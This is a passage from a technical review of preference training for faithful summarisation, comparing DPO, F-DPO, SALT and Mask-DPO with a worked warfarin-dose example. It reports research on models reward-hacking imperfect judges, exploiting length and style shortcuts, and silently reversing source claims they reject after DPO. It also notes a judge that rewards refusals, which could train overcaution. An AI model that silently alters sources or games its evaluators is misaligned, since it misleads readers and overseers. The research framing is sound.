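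New samples helped a great deal on mathematics and chat. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that sampling throughout training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, by 56.6% relative to ordinary DPO with fixed pairs. Refreshing the samples only now and then worked nearly as well. Kim and colleagues found smaller benefits on chat. They replaced the preferred responses in a dataset with the best of the model's own samples, and the resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. A second round raised this to 58.6%.

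*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite in a study of training across languages. On Danish tasks, DPO with fixed pairs from the model itself raised the average score by about 0.6, while sampling throughout training left it within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper attributes the weaker result to the separate reward model that ranked the responses. When the model being trained keeps generating text for the same reward model to rank, it can find and exploit features that the reward model overrates. With fixed pairs, the reward model ranks the responses only once, so the model being trained can't keep testing new outputs against it.

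This risk also applies to summaries, because a faithfulness checker is a separate and imperfect judge. A summariser trained repeatedly on those of its own outputs that SummaC scores highly could learn to raise its score by copying sentences from the source. The risk is lower in mathematics because a program can often check the final answer exactly.

None of these studies compares on-policy and off-policy pairs for faithful summarisation while keeping the labels equally accurate. The closest evidence is from SYNFAC-EDIT, whose correction pairs helped GPT-2 but not Llama 2, though the labels on those pairs were unreliable. Liu and colleagues' random pairs were fully on-policy and barely changed the rate of contradictions, so using the model's own errors helps little unless the ranking identifies them.

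## Pairs that reward something other than factuality

The DPO loss does not refer to facts. Training widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred and dispreferred summaries, and the model learns whatever most consistently separates them. SYNFAC-EDIT and MPO at least use labels meant to reward faithfulness, even if some of those labels were wrong. Many preference datasets reward something else, such as general quality or harmlessness, and training on them can make summaries less faithful.

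### What human raters overlook

A person comparing two summaries weighs coverage, fluency, tone and accuracy together, then records a single choice. Choi and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) as showing that these choices often overlook factuality and consistency. Ye and colleagues add that this happens even when annotators are told to consider factuality.

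Choi and colleagues also compared human choices with AlignScore on 100 Reddit posts, each with two summaries, one scoring above 50 and one below. People chose the higher-scoring summary for 69 of the posts. AlignScore is imperfect, so some of the other 31 choices may have been right. But if it was correct every time, training on these choices would push a model towards the less factual summary in almost a third of the pairs.

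Both research groups tested models trained on people's overall preferences between TL;DR summaries. The table gives AlignScores with beam search.

| Model | Study | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Choi | 89.2 | 88.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | Ye | 89.6 | – | 81.5 |
| BART | Ye | 84.9 | – | 73.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Ye | 91.4 | – | 90.2 |

Every score fell, though LLaMA's fell only slightly, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on human preferences. The two GPT-J results with PPO come from the same publicly released model, so they count as one piece of evidence.

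The drop with DPO was only 1.1 points, and more SFT on human references lowered GPT-J's score further, to 87.3. Comparing this DPO model with GPT-J after MPO is a better test of the labels, since Choi and colleagues used the same starting model, loss and settings for both. The DPO model, trained on human preferences, scored 3.5 points lower than the MPO model, although it had many more training pairs.

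PPO did more damage than DPO, but these results don't show that it is a worse algorithm. Choi and colleagues downloaded a finished PPO model, which may have had more training on human preferences than their DPO model. The size of the damage also depends on the metric. In Choi and colleagues' tests, GPT-J's FactCC score fell from 64.2 to 54.4 after PPO, while Ye and colleagues recorded a rise from 30.9 to 34.1.

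### Length and style as shortcuts

People and language models often prefer more detailed summaries. When Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its choices, they found that the summaries it preferred contained excessive detail. Their model left out some of this detail, which reduced the risk of errors. If ChatGPT had labelled the training pairs, the preferred summaries would probably have been longer on average.

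A model can exploit a difference in length because a summary's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred summary has 40 tokens and the dispreferred one has 25. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the log-likelihood of the preferred summary rises by 4 and that of the dispreferred one by 2.5. The preferred summary gains 1.5 more, regardless of their content.

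The model can also learn to stop later. A summary ends when the model generates a special end token. Suppose one summary stops after 25 tokens and the other continues, and the end token has a probability of 0.3 at that point in both. Cutting this probability to 0.05 lowers the log-likelihood of the summary that stops by 1.8 and raises that of the summary that continues by 0.3. This change widens the gap between them by 2.1 without teaching the model anything about the patient's dose. The model will write longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

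The model can learn style differences instead of factuality when people wrote the preferred summaries and a machine wrote or edited the others. As with *TrueBrief*'s heavy paraphrases, it can lower the loss by avoiding phrases the machine often uses. These phrases recur across many pairs, while a particular factual error may appear in only one.

The usual remedy is to pair texts of similar length, as in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. With summaries of 40 and 36 tokens, raising every token's log-probability by 0.1 would widen the gap by only 0.4.

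There is little direct evidence on how much length matters by itself. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing it, but they removed their controls on length, repetition and claim count all at once. Counting how often the preferred summary is the longer one is an easy check to run on a dataset before training. If it is the longer one in 70% of pairs, the model can learn to prefer longer summaries.

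### Repairing labels with F-DPO

Another approach is to keep a general preference dataset and change the labels that conflict with factuality. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) do this with F-DPO, described in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. In their example, a rater prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the one-word answer "Canberra". *FLAME* (2024) had earlier tried to make this kind of training more factual with several training stages and separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. F-DPO has one stage and needs only a yes-or-no factuality label for each response.

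Chaduvula and colleagues started from about 80,000 pairs of chatbot responses with preference labels from people and models. They prepared the data as follows.

1. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as factual or hallucinated.
2. A language model rewrites some of the correct responses to include two or three plausible errors, which supplies more hallucinated examples.
3. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the other is factual, a program swaps their preference labels.

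The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the preferred response was factual and the other hallucinated. Both responses were factual in 15,000 pairs and both hallucinated in 10,000, and F-DPO trains on these with the ordinary DPO loss. For the 20,000 mixed pairs, it subtracts a constant, λ, from the gap:

L = −log σ(β × (h − λ))

Here h is the gap before beta scales it. The model has to open a much wider gap before the loss becomes small.

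Suppose a rater compared two summaries of the invented discharge note and preferred a warm, well-organised one that gave the wrong dose, 50 mg, to a blunt one that gave the right dose. F-DPO would swap the labels and then apply the new loss. The table shows the pair's weight in training if beta is 0.1.

| Gap | DPO | F-DPO, λ = 20 | F-DPO, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
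| 30 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a λ of 100. With a beta of 0.1, the weight then starts at twice its ordinary value and barely falls until the gap is very large. This makes the loss close to the unweighted one that caused Rafailov and colleagues' model to repeat "when" for several lines. F-DPO's models did not collapse like this, plausibly because the learning rate was low and more than half of the pairs kept their ordinary weight.

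The constant can also reduce the effect of mislabelled pairs whose labels haven't been swapped. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the other is factual, the formula adds λ to the gap instead of subtracting it. With the same settings, the pair's starting weight would be about 0.00005, so the pair would have almost no effect on training unless its labels were swapped.

### How well F-DPO worked

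Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models on prompts held out from the same dataset. GPT-4o-mini scored each response for factuality from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated responses.

| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
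| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

Swapping labels and subtracting λ each helped on their own. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate under DPO fell from 8.0% to 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with subtracting λ alone, and 0.8% with both. Gemma-2-9B did best with swapping alone, at 6.4%.

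The benefits mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, hallucinated in 1.7% of responses before training and 3.0% after F-DPO. The other models changed by two percentage points or less. Most of them already made few errors on these prompts, so there was little room to improve. Results were better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with one correct answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

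GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels for training and also scored the held-out responses, so a model could do well by learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample, but some of them reflect something other than factuality. When one model complied with a request to help break an agency's encryption, the judge gave the response 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal and unethical actions. It gave a refusal 9 out of 10. A model trained on such labels may learn to refuse more often, which would raise its factuality score.

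F-DPO also aims at truth about the world and has no source document to check against. If someone used its factuality labels unchanged for summaries, a summary that faithfully repeated an article's false claim would count as hallucinated. F-DPO could then swap the preference labels to favour a summary that had corrected the claim without saying so.

### Summaries of claims the model rejects

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models already make such corrections. They built 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair used the same template and differed only in the claim. The documents averaged 264 words and presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs.

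The models had to summarise each document in one sentence. A language model judge then sorted the summaries into eight types, two of which counted as faithful. A faithful summary either reported the claim as written or reported it and added a clearly separate note of disagreement. The other types included hedging, refusing and silent reversal, in which the summary states the opposite of the source's claim without marking the change. As a check, five people labelled 100 of the summaries, and the majority agreed with the judge every time on whether a summary was faithful.

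The main measure is the faithfulness gap, the percentage of summaries that are faithful when the model accepts the claim minus the percentage when it rejects the claim. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 points across the 22 models and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 model families show when the faithfulness gap appears, because their developers released versions from after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

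| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. After DPO, they still summarised 96% to 98% of the accepted claims faithfully, so they had not simply become worse at summarising.

The change was greatest for 386 pairs of documents on sensitive subjects, such as dangerous health advice, scientific misinformation and social stereotypes. When Tulu 3 70B rejected the claim, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% after SFT to 36.3% after DPO. Silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. In the 8B model, silent reversals rose from 10.1% to 37.8%. Silent reversals are more misleading than hedges because readers get no sign that something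 may be wrong and are left believing that the source made the opposite claim.

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from hallucination because it changes content already in the source. But a reversed claim is an intrinsic hallucination by the usual definition, because the source contradicts it. The benchmarks they reviewed would mostly miss it, since the benchmarks' source texts rarely contain claims that a model has learned to change.

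The same habit could cause harm in a hospital. Suppose the doctor who wrote the invented note had typed 5,000 mg instead of 500 mg. A faithful summary would repeat the figure, ideally with a separate warning, and the GP could query it. A model that silently wrote 500 mg would happen to be right about this patient, but it would hide the error in the record. If another patient's unusual dose was intentional, "correcting" it would introduce an error.

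The documents' official tone affected how the models failed. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 37% to 46% of the responses were unfaithful, but most of these hedged. Across two kinds of prompt and 4,592 responses, the judge found only two silent reversals. None of the seven was a Tulu or OLMo model, so it is unclear how often those models would reverse ordinary posts.

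### Why the gap grows during DPO

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable sources as dispreferred, because the labels favour helpful and harmless answers. They did not count how many pairs in Tulu 3's data do this, so their explanation is a hypothesis, which their other experiments only partly support.

In one experiment, the researchers trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B on the Tulu 3 data, with and without safety-related examples. A language model identified the responses to remove, such as refusals, warnings and cautious rewording. The researchers then repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The table gives the faithfulness gaps.

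| Subject of the documents | SFT, all data | SFT, no safety data | DPO, all data | DPO, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive claims | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested opinions | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All documents | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data narrowed the gap on sensitive claims by about a fifth. But even without those data, the overall gap more than doubled during DPO, from 8.7 to 20.2 points, so most of the increase must have another cause.

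One possible explanation is a general preference for true answers over false ones. This preference suits most conversations, but it could lead a model to replace a source's false claim with a true one. That would explain why the gap also grew for facts and mathematics, where safety plays no part, and why there was almost no gap for contested opinions, where the model has no settled answer to substitute.

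Zahraei and colleagues looked for such a preference in Tulu 3's reward model. They wrote faithful and unfaithful responses from templates, keeping length, tone and fluency the same, and compared the scores. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs about contested opinions and 79% of pairs about sensitive claims. The figure was 50% for health misinformation, no better than chance, and 23% for false facts such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, where the model usually favoured the correction. But the model usually favoured the faithful response in mathematics, so a preference for truth cannot explain the whole pattern.

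The result for sensitive claims changed when Zahraei and colleagues replaced the templates with real model outputs. The reward model then scored unfaithful responses slightly higher on average, although the difference was well within chance. The researchers attribute the change to writing quality, since the models' unfaithful responses were often fluent, well-structured corrections. A preference for faithfulness seen when style is held constant can disappear when style varies, as it does in most preference datasets.

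They also examined whether DPO had changed the probabilities of faithful and unfaithful summaries. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final OLMo 3 7B model and calculated how much more likely each summary became when the model could see the source, then repeated the calculation with the earlier versions of the model. On sensitive subjects, the faithful summaries had the larger increase less often after DPO than after SFT, though still more than half the time. On other subjects there was little drop.

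None of these experiments separates the effect of the DPO algorithm from that of the data. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that another algorithm trained on the same preferences might produce the same gap, and that testing this would require training several algorithms on identical data. They also point out that SFT had already produced 40% to 45% of the final gap in their training runs. The drop in AlignScore after PPO on TL;DR is another reason to suspect the preference data, since PPO uses a different loss from DPO.

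### Rebuilding the pairs

If the labels are at fault, better labels should help. Zahraei and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B and repeated the DPO stage with 1,119 new pairs. Each source contained a claim that the model rejected, and only the preferred summary was faithful to the source. For this test they left out the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the gap for the original DPO model is 21.6 points instead of 26.1.

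| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Faithful, accepted claims | Faithful, rejected claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| Original DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
| DPO with new pairs | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

The model trained on the new pairs had half the gap of the original DPO model. But the SFT model is a fairer baseline for judging the effect of the pairs, because training started from it. On rejected claims, the new model was no more faithful than the SFT model, and possibly a little less. Its gap was wider than the SFT model's mainly because it had improved on accepted claims. Training on the new pairs avoided most of the damage done by the original DPO stage, but there is no sign that it made the model better at reporting claims it rejects.

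Zahraei and colleagues did not test the new model's general abilities or safety, so it is unknown whether the change made either worse. The original DPO stage was meant to improve both, and training on 1,119 pairs about faithful summaries is unlikely to reproduce all of its effects.

Changing the prompt is easier, but its effects were inconsistent. Zahraei and colleagues told the models to report only what the document states and add no opinion. On rejected claims, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 65.5% to 77.2% for Tulu 3 70B after DPO, but lowered it from 73.2% to 68.0% for the final 8B model. For Gemma 3 12B, the share fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Many of Gemma's faithful summaries had reported the claim and added a separate note of disagreement, which the new instruction did not allow.

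## How the loss treats correct words inside a bad summary

Even when the label on a pair is right, it applies to the whole summary. A faulty summary may contain one wrong number and twenty correct words, and DPO treats them all as dispreferred. The effect depends on how closely the two summaries resemble each other.

### Splitting the loss into tokens

A summary's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, so the gap h inside the DPO loss is also a sum. Write s for the change in one token's log-probability since training began, given the source and the tokens before it. Then

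h = (s₁⁺ + s₂⁺ + … ) − (s₁⁻ + s₂⁻ + … )

where the first bracket covers the tokens of the preferred summary and the second those of the dispreferred one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the DPO loss token by token and treat beta times s as the reward for a single token. They prove that these token rewards can represent any preference that a whole-summary reward can. But the loss contains only the total, so the model has to work out from many pairs which tokens deserve the credit or the blame.

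In each training step, every token of the dispreferred summary receives the same weight, σ(−m), whether it is right or wrong, but the effect on each token depends on its current probability, p. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − p. This gradient is only 0.01 for a word that the model is 99% sure of, such as "of" after "a dose", and 0.8 for a word with a probability of 0.2. Training therefore barely lowers the scores of words that grammar dictates, but it lowers the score of a freely chosen phrase about as much as that of a wrong dose.

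### When only the dose differs

In this example, the preferred summary is "Discharged on 5 mg of warfarin daily" and the dispreferred one has 50 mg instead, which would be a dangerous daily dose of this blood thinner. We assume each word or number is one token. The table gives invented values of s partway through training.

| Token | s, preferred | s, dispreferred | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
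| Discharged | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| on | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 5 / 50 | 0.30 | −2.10 | 2.40 |
| mg | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| of | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| warfarin | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| daily | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.39 | −2.31 | 2.70 |

"Discharged" and "on" have the same source and the same preceding words in both summaries, so their values of s are identical. These values and their gradients cancel exactly, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises the two words.

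The two doses occupy the same position. The gradient there makes a specific correction that SFT cannot, raising the raw score of "5", lowering that of "50" by the same amount, and leaving the raw scores of all other tokens unchanged.

After the dose, the two summaries use the same words in different contexts. Training raises the probability of "warfarin" after "5 mg of" and lowers it after "50 mg of". These contexts are nearly the same, so the two updates to the model mostly cancel out. What remains is fairly harmless because it mainly affects what the model writes after it has written the wrong dose. In this example, the dose accounts for 89% of the gap.

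*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that would remove the remainder. This version compares only the edited passage with the original, starting from the text they share, so the loss for this pair would contain just "5" and "50". The paper intends it for correcting chains of reasoning and leaves testing to future work.

### When the whole summary differs

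Suppose the preferred summary stays the same but the rejected one is a full rewrite: "The patient went home taking warfarin, a blood thinner, at a dose of 50 mg each day." The summaries differ from their first word, so no later token has the same context in both, and no terms in the loss cancel exactly. Training lowers the probability of the correct phrases "The patient went home" and "a blood thinner" along with that of the incorrect "50".

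The rewrite has 20 tokens, counting punctuation. If each token's log-probability falls by 0.3 and the preferred summary's doesn't change, the gap reaches 6. The wrong dose accounts for a twentieth of this. If its probability was 0.20, it is now 0.15, so the model is only about a quarter less likely to write 50 mg at that point. The accurate phrase "The patient went home" is now less than a third as likely as before. The lost probability goes to other wordings, which may be better or worse.

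Other pairs can undo some of this damage. If the same model wrote all the summaries, "The patient went home" should appear about as often in preferred summaries as in dispreferred ones, so training raises and lowers its probability by roughly equal amounts. Wrong doses appear more often in dispreferred summaries, so training lowers their probability overall. This averaging explains how labels on whole summaries can teach a model about facts. It fails when one writer supplies the preferred summaries and another the dispreferred ones.

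### Which tokens trained models blame

To see which words DPO penalises in practice, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on human preferences between TL;DR summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. When they coloured each token by its reward, the false salary and job level stood out, while the surrounding words kept similar values in both versions. The second error stood out even with the first already in the preceding text.

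This suggests that training on whole-summary labels can teach a model to single out errors, even though nobody marked which words were wrong. But the evidence is a handful of coloured examples with no overall score, and a salary of 250k for an entry-level applicant is an easy error to spot.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of alignment methods, reports a contrary result from a similar picture of one pair of chatbot responses. The prompt asked for five numbers in descending order. A DPO variant called DPO-BMC gave high rewards to the important words "descending order" and low rewards to the wrong tokens. The study presents the contrast with ordinary DPO as evidence that ordinary DPO's token preferences are imprecise.

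*Se-DPO* (2026) describes a method that learns during training how much credit to give each token. In one run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early on were still there at the end. Token weights chosen before training could therefore become outdated, although a factual error remains an error throughout.

### Whether DPO punishes the words it rewards

Mishra and colleagues argue in SYNFAC-EDIT that DPO may work poorly on lightly edited pairs, because it rewards many tokens in the preferred summary and penalises the same tokens in the rejected one. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) had made much the same argument about summaries corrected by clinicians in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*.

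The description is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. When a word has the same context in both summaries, the reward and the penalty cancel, so the word's probability doesn't change. DPO penalises the error most precisely in the pair with one altered dose. Correct words are penalised in rewritten pairs, and neither paper identifies those pairs as the problem for DPO.

Mishra and colleagues' results offer a rough test of whether word overlap between the original and damaged summaries harms DPO. DPO did no worse with GPT-4's edits than with GPT-3.5's, although the overlap (ROUGE-1, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.86 for GPT-4's and 0.55 for GPT-3.5's. GPT-2's win rate over SFT was 78% with GPT-4's edits and 62% with GPT-3.5's, and Llama 2's was 60% with both. GPT-4's edits were also more often truly harmful, so their small size may not be why GPT-2 did better with them.

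DPO has two weaknesses on lightly edited pairs. The loss depends only on the gap between the two summaries' implicit rewards, so it doesn't train the model to keep the shared words likely. The shared words' contributions to the loss also cancel exactly only up to the first edit, because the words after it have slightly different contexts in the two summaries. If the error is in the opening line of a long summary, most of the shared words don't cancel exactly.

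### SALT

Yao and colleagues proposed sequence alignment (un)likelihood training, or SALT, which treats changed and unchanged words differently. SALT first aligns the two summaries using the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which matches tokens in order and leaves gaps where they don't correspond. In one of their examples, a model writes "patient takes one aspirin daily" and an editor changes this to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The algorithm matches "patient" and "aspirin". It marks "takes", "one" and "daily" as appearing only in the dispreferred version, and "doesn't want to take" as appearing only in the preferred one.

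The loss then has three parts:

L = −a Σ log p(shared tokens) − b Σ log p(preferred-only tokens) − c Σ log(1 − p(dispreferred-only tokens))

Here a, b and c are positive weights. The first two parts are ordinary SFT, and the third is the unlikelihood loss. (Both papers print formulas that contradict their own descriptions. Yao and colleagues apply the lowering loss to newly added words, and Mishra and colleagues have a sign that works only if the third weight is negative. The version here follows their descriptions.)

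For the warfarin pair with one altered dose, SALT lowers the probability of "50" and raises the probability of "5". It also raises the probability of all the words the two summaries share, which DPO leaves unchanged. Unlike DPO, SALT has no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair.

Mishra and colleagues trained models with both losses on the same edited pairs. The table shows each model's UMLS-F1 and how often students preferred it to its SFT version.

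| Model and pairs | Editor | DPO wins | SALT wins | DPO UMLS-F1 | SALT UMLS-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, damaged references | GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 34.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-2, corrected summaries | GPT-4 | 72% | 74% | 33.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama 2, damaged references | GPT-4 | 60% | 74% | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-2, damaged references | GPT-3.5 | 62% | 44% | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| GPT-2, corrected summaries | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 53% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
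| Llama 2, damaged references | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 56% | 36.3 | 36.9 |

With GPT-4's edits, SALT won more often than DPO in two of the three rows. Its largest lead was 74% to 60%, for Llama 2. That is 37 wins against 30 out of 50, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. With GPT-3.5's edits, DPO won more often in all three rows, and the students preferred plain SFT to SALT for GPT-2 trained on damaged references. No single row is strong evidence, but the change from one editor to the other is consistent.

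SALT had the higher UMLS-F1 in five of the six rows, even where it won fewer comparisons. Part of its loss is SFT on the preferred summary. When the rejected summary is a damaged reference, the preferred summary is the original reference, which UMLS-F1 also uses for scoring. Mishra and colleagues did not add SFT to the DPO loss, so it is unclear how much of SALT's advantage comes from targeting the changed words rather than from extra training on good summaries.

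The original study comes closer to separating the two. Yao and colleagues trained T5-small, an older and much smaller model, on 1,279 short note sections that clinicians or scribes had edited. SFT on the edited versions gave a UMLS-F1 of 61.0, and adding the penalty on deleted words raised it to 62.1, but the 95% confidence intervals, about one point either way, overlap. With T5-large, the two methods scored almost the same, 64.9 and 65.0, though that model was trained on corrections to T5-small's summaries, not its own.

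They also compared SALT with DPO on these edits, using the smallest GPT-2. SALT's ROUGE-1 was 39.4, against 37.9 for DPO with beta at 0.1 and 37.2 with beta at 0.5. They then measured how often the preferred version in a test pair had gained more probability than the dispreferred one, which is what DPO trains for. With DPO this happened in 48% of pairs at the lower beta and 53% at the higher one, both close to chance, compared with 59% for SALT. The DPO models had evidently learned very little that carried over to new notes, so they are a weak baseline.

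### Why alignment fails on rewrites

Alignment compares words, not their meanings. The rewritten warfarin summary shares "mg", "of" and "warfarin" with the preferred one, but in reverse order. Since the algorithm must keep words in order, it can match only one of the three. If it matches "mg", it labels "warfarin" as dispreferred, and SALT lowers the word's probability even though the drug is right. SALT likewise lowers the probability of "The patient went home" and "a blood thinner". On a full rewrite, SALT therefore penalises the same correct phrases as DPO.

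Mishra and colleagues attribute SALT's poor results with GPT-3.5 to this, because GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences. Yao and colleagues had already compared edits with rewrites. Real edits changed 6% of tokens, while 46% differed when they aligned a model's summaries with references that people had written independently.

To make the independent references usable, Yao and colleagues discarded pairs in which more than 60% of the tokens differed and ignored any changed token that stood alone between matching ones. This reduced the share of changed tokens to 19% and removed 21% of the data. They ignored isolated changes because these are often punctuation or plurals, but a dose is often an isolated token too. Under this rule the "50" in the warfarin pair would count as unchanged, and SALT would raise its probability. They suggest restricting the alignment to medical terms, which would reduce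 the noise, although a list of terms without numbers would still exclude the dose.

### Masking sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, use a fact-checker instead of alignment to decide which parts of a text should count. In their loss, the preferred text contributes only its correct sentences and the dispreferred text only its incorrect ones:

L = −log σ(β [Σ s over correct sentences in y⁺ − Σ s over incorrect sentences in y⁻])

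This addresses two faults of whole-text labels. DPO rewards any errors in the preferred text, as well as punishing correct statements in the other.

Their task was answering questions, not summarising. Llama-3.1-8B generated 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, and a model called ANAH-v2 checked every sentence against a reference document. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed the pair for each question. The table gives results on 177 new questions. The fourth column gives the percentage of sentences that ANAH-v2 judged correct, and FactScore is a separate check.

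| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | ANAH-v2 score | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 461 | 476 | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5 | 25.6 |

Ordinary DPO achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on both measures. It removed 270 incorrect sentences and only 14 correct ones, so penalising whole answers did little visible harm to correct content. This is consistent with the loss's upward and downward pushes on correct sentences roughly balancing across pairs written by one model.

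Masking still helped, and with a third of the questions Mask-DPO scored 69.0, slightly more than DPO did with all of them. But ANAH-v2 labelled the training data and also scored the results. Measured by FactScore, masking helped less, by 2.1 points, and the model gave no more correct facts per answer than the untrained model. On biographies, which the model had not trained on, correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2 per answer, while incorrect ones fell from 31.6 to 15.2. The model can evidently write fewer correct facts even when training doesn't penalise correct sentences.

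The source of the pairs mattered more than the mask. When a different model wrote the answers, Mask-DPO scored 59.4, a drop of 18 points, while removing the mask lowered the score by 9. When Llama wrote the preferred answers with the reference document and the dispreferred ones without it, the score fell to 39.4, below that of the untrained model. Masking can't remove a difference in style between two sets of sentences, because the sentences left unmasked are still in their writer's style.

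Sentence labels may be too coarse to help with short summaries. Each warfarin summary is a single sentence, so the mask would keep every word and Mask-DPO would be the same as DPO. The same is true of most one-sentence XSum summaries. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that labels for clauses or phrases would be better, but say no available annotator provides them.

### Labelling the wrong words directly

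Huang and colleagues did have labels for phrases, because GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. Four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters wrote the summaries, of which 64,219 had no marked error and 47,678 had at least one. The researchers trained each model on the clean summaries with SFT. For the other summaries, they used unlikelihood training or gradient ascent to lower the probability of only the marked tokens. The summaries were not in pairs, so the loss had no term that raised or lowered the probability of a correct phrase in a bad summary.

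They also tried task vector negation, which trains one copy of the model on the clean summaries and another on the faulty ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in parameters to the original model and subtracts part of the second's. The table gives AlignScores on dialogues, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | SFT on clean summaries | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
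|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86.8 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 87.1 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 89.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.8 |

Unlikelihood training on marked words worked best for the two small models, and task vector negation worked best for the two large ones. Huang and colleagues describe task vector negation as learning from whole faulty summaries, including the correct words. If so, the best results for the larger models did not depend on knowing which words were wrong. One possible reason is that the method subtracts the changes from a copy trained on faulty summaries and adds those from a copy trained on clean ones, so changes common to both cancel, much as shared text cancels in DPO.

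The study has no DPO baseline, so it cannot show whether marking words works better than comparing summaries. Huang and colleagues also did not check GPT-4o's labels against human labels, and they call the reliability of GPT-4o's labels an open question.

### When finer labels are worth having

Sentence labels sometimes require no extra work. Gu and colleagues had to judge every sentence in about 257,000 answers to rank them, and plain DPO used the same rankings, so adding the mask required no further labelling. A rule such as MPO's, which always prefers the beam-search summary, needs no checker, but adding a mask would require one. Pairs with planted errors don't need a checker even for the mask, because the program that changes 5 mg to 50 mg can record which token it changed. But DPO already finds the error in those pairs without a mask. Finer labels can help most when a model has written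 both summaries freely, and a checker has to find the errors in those summaries.

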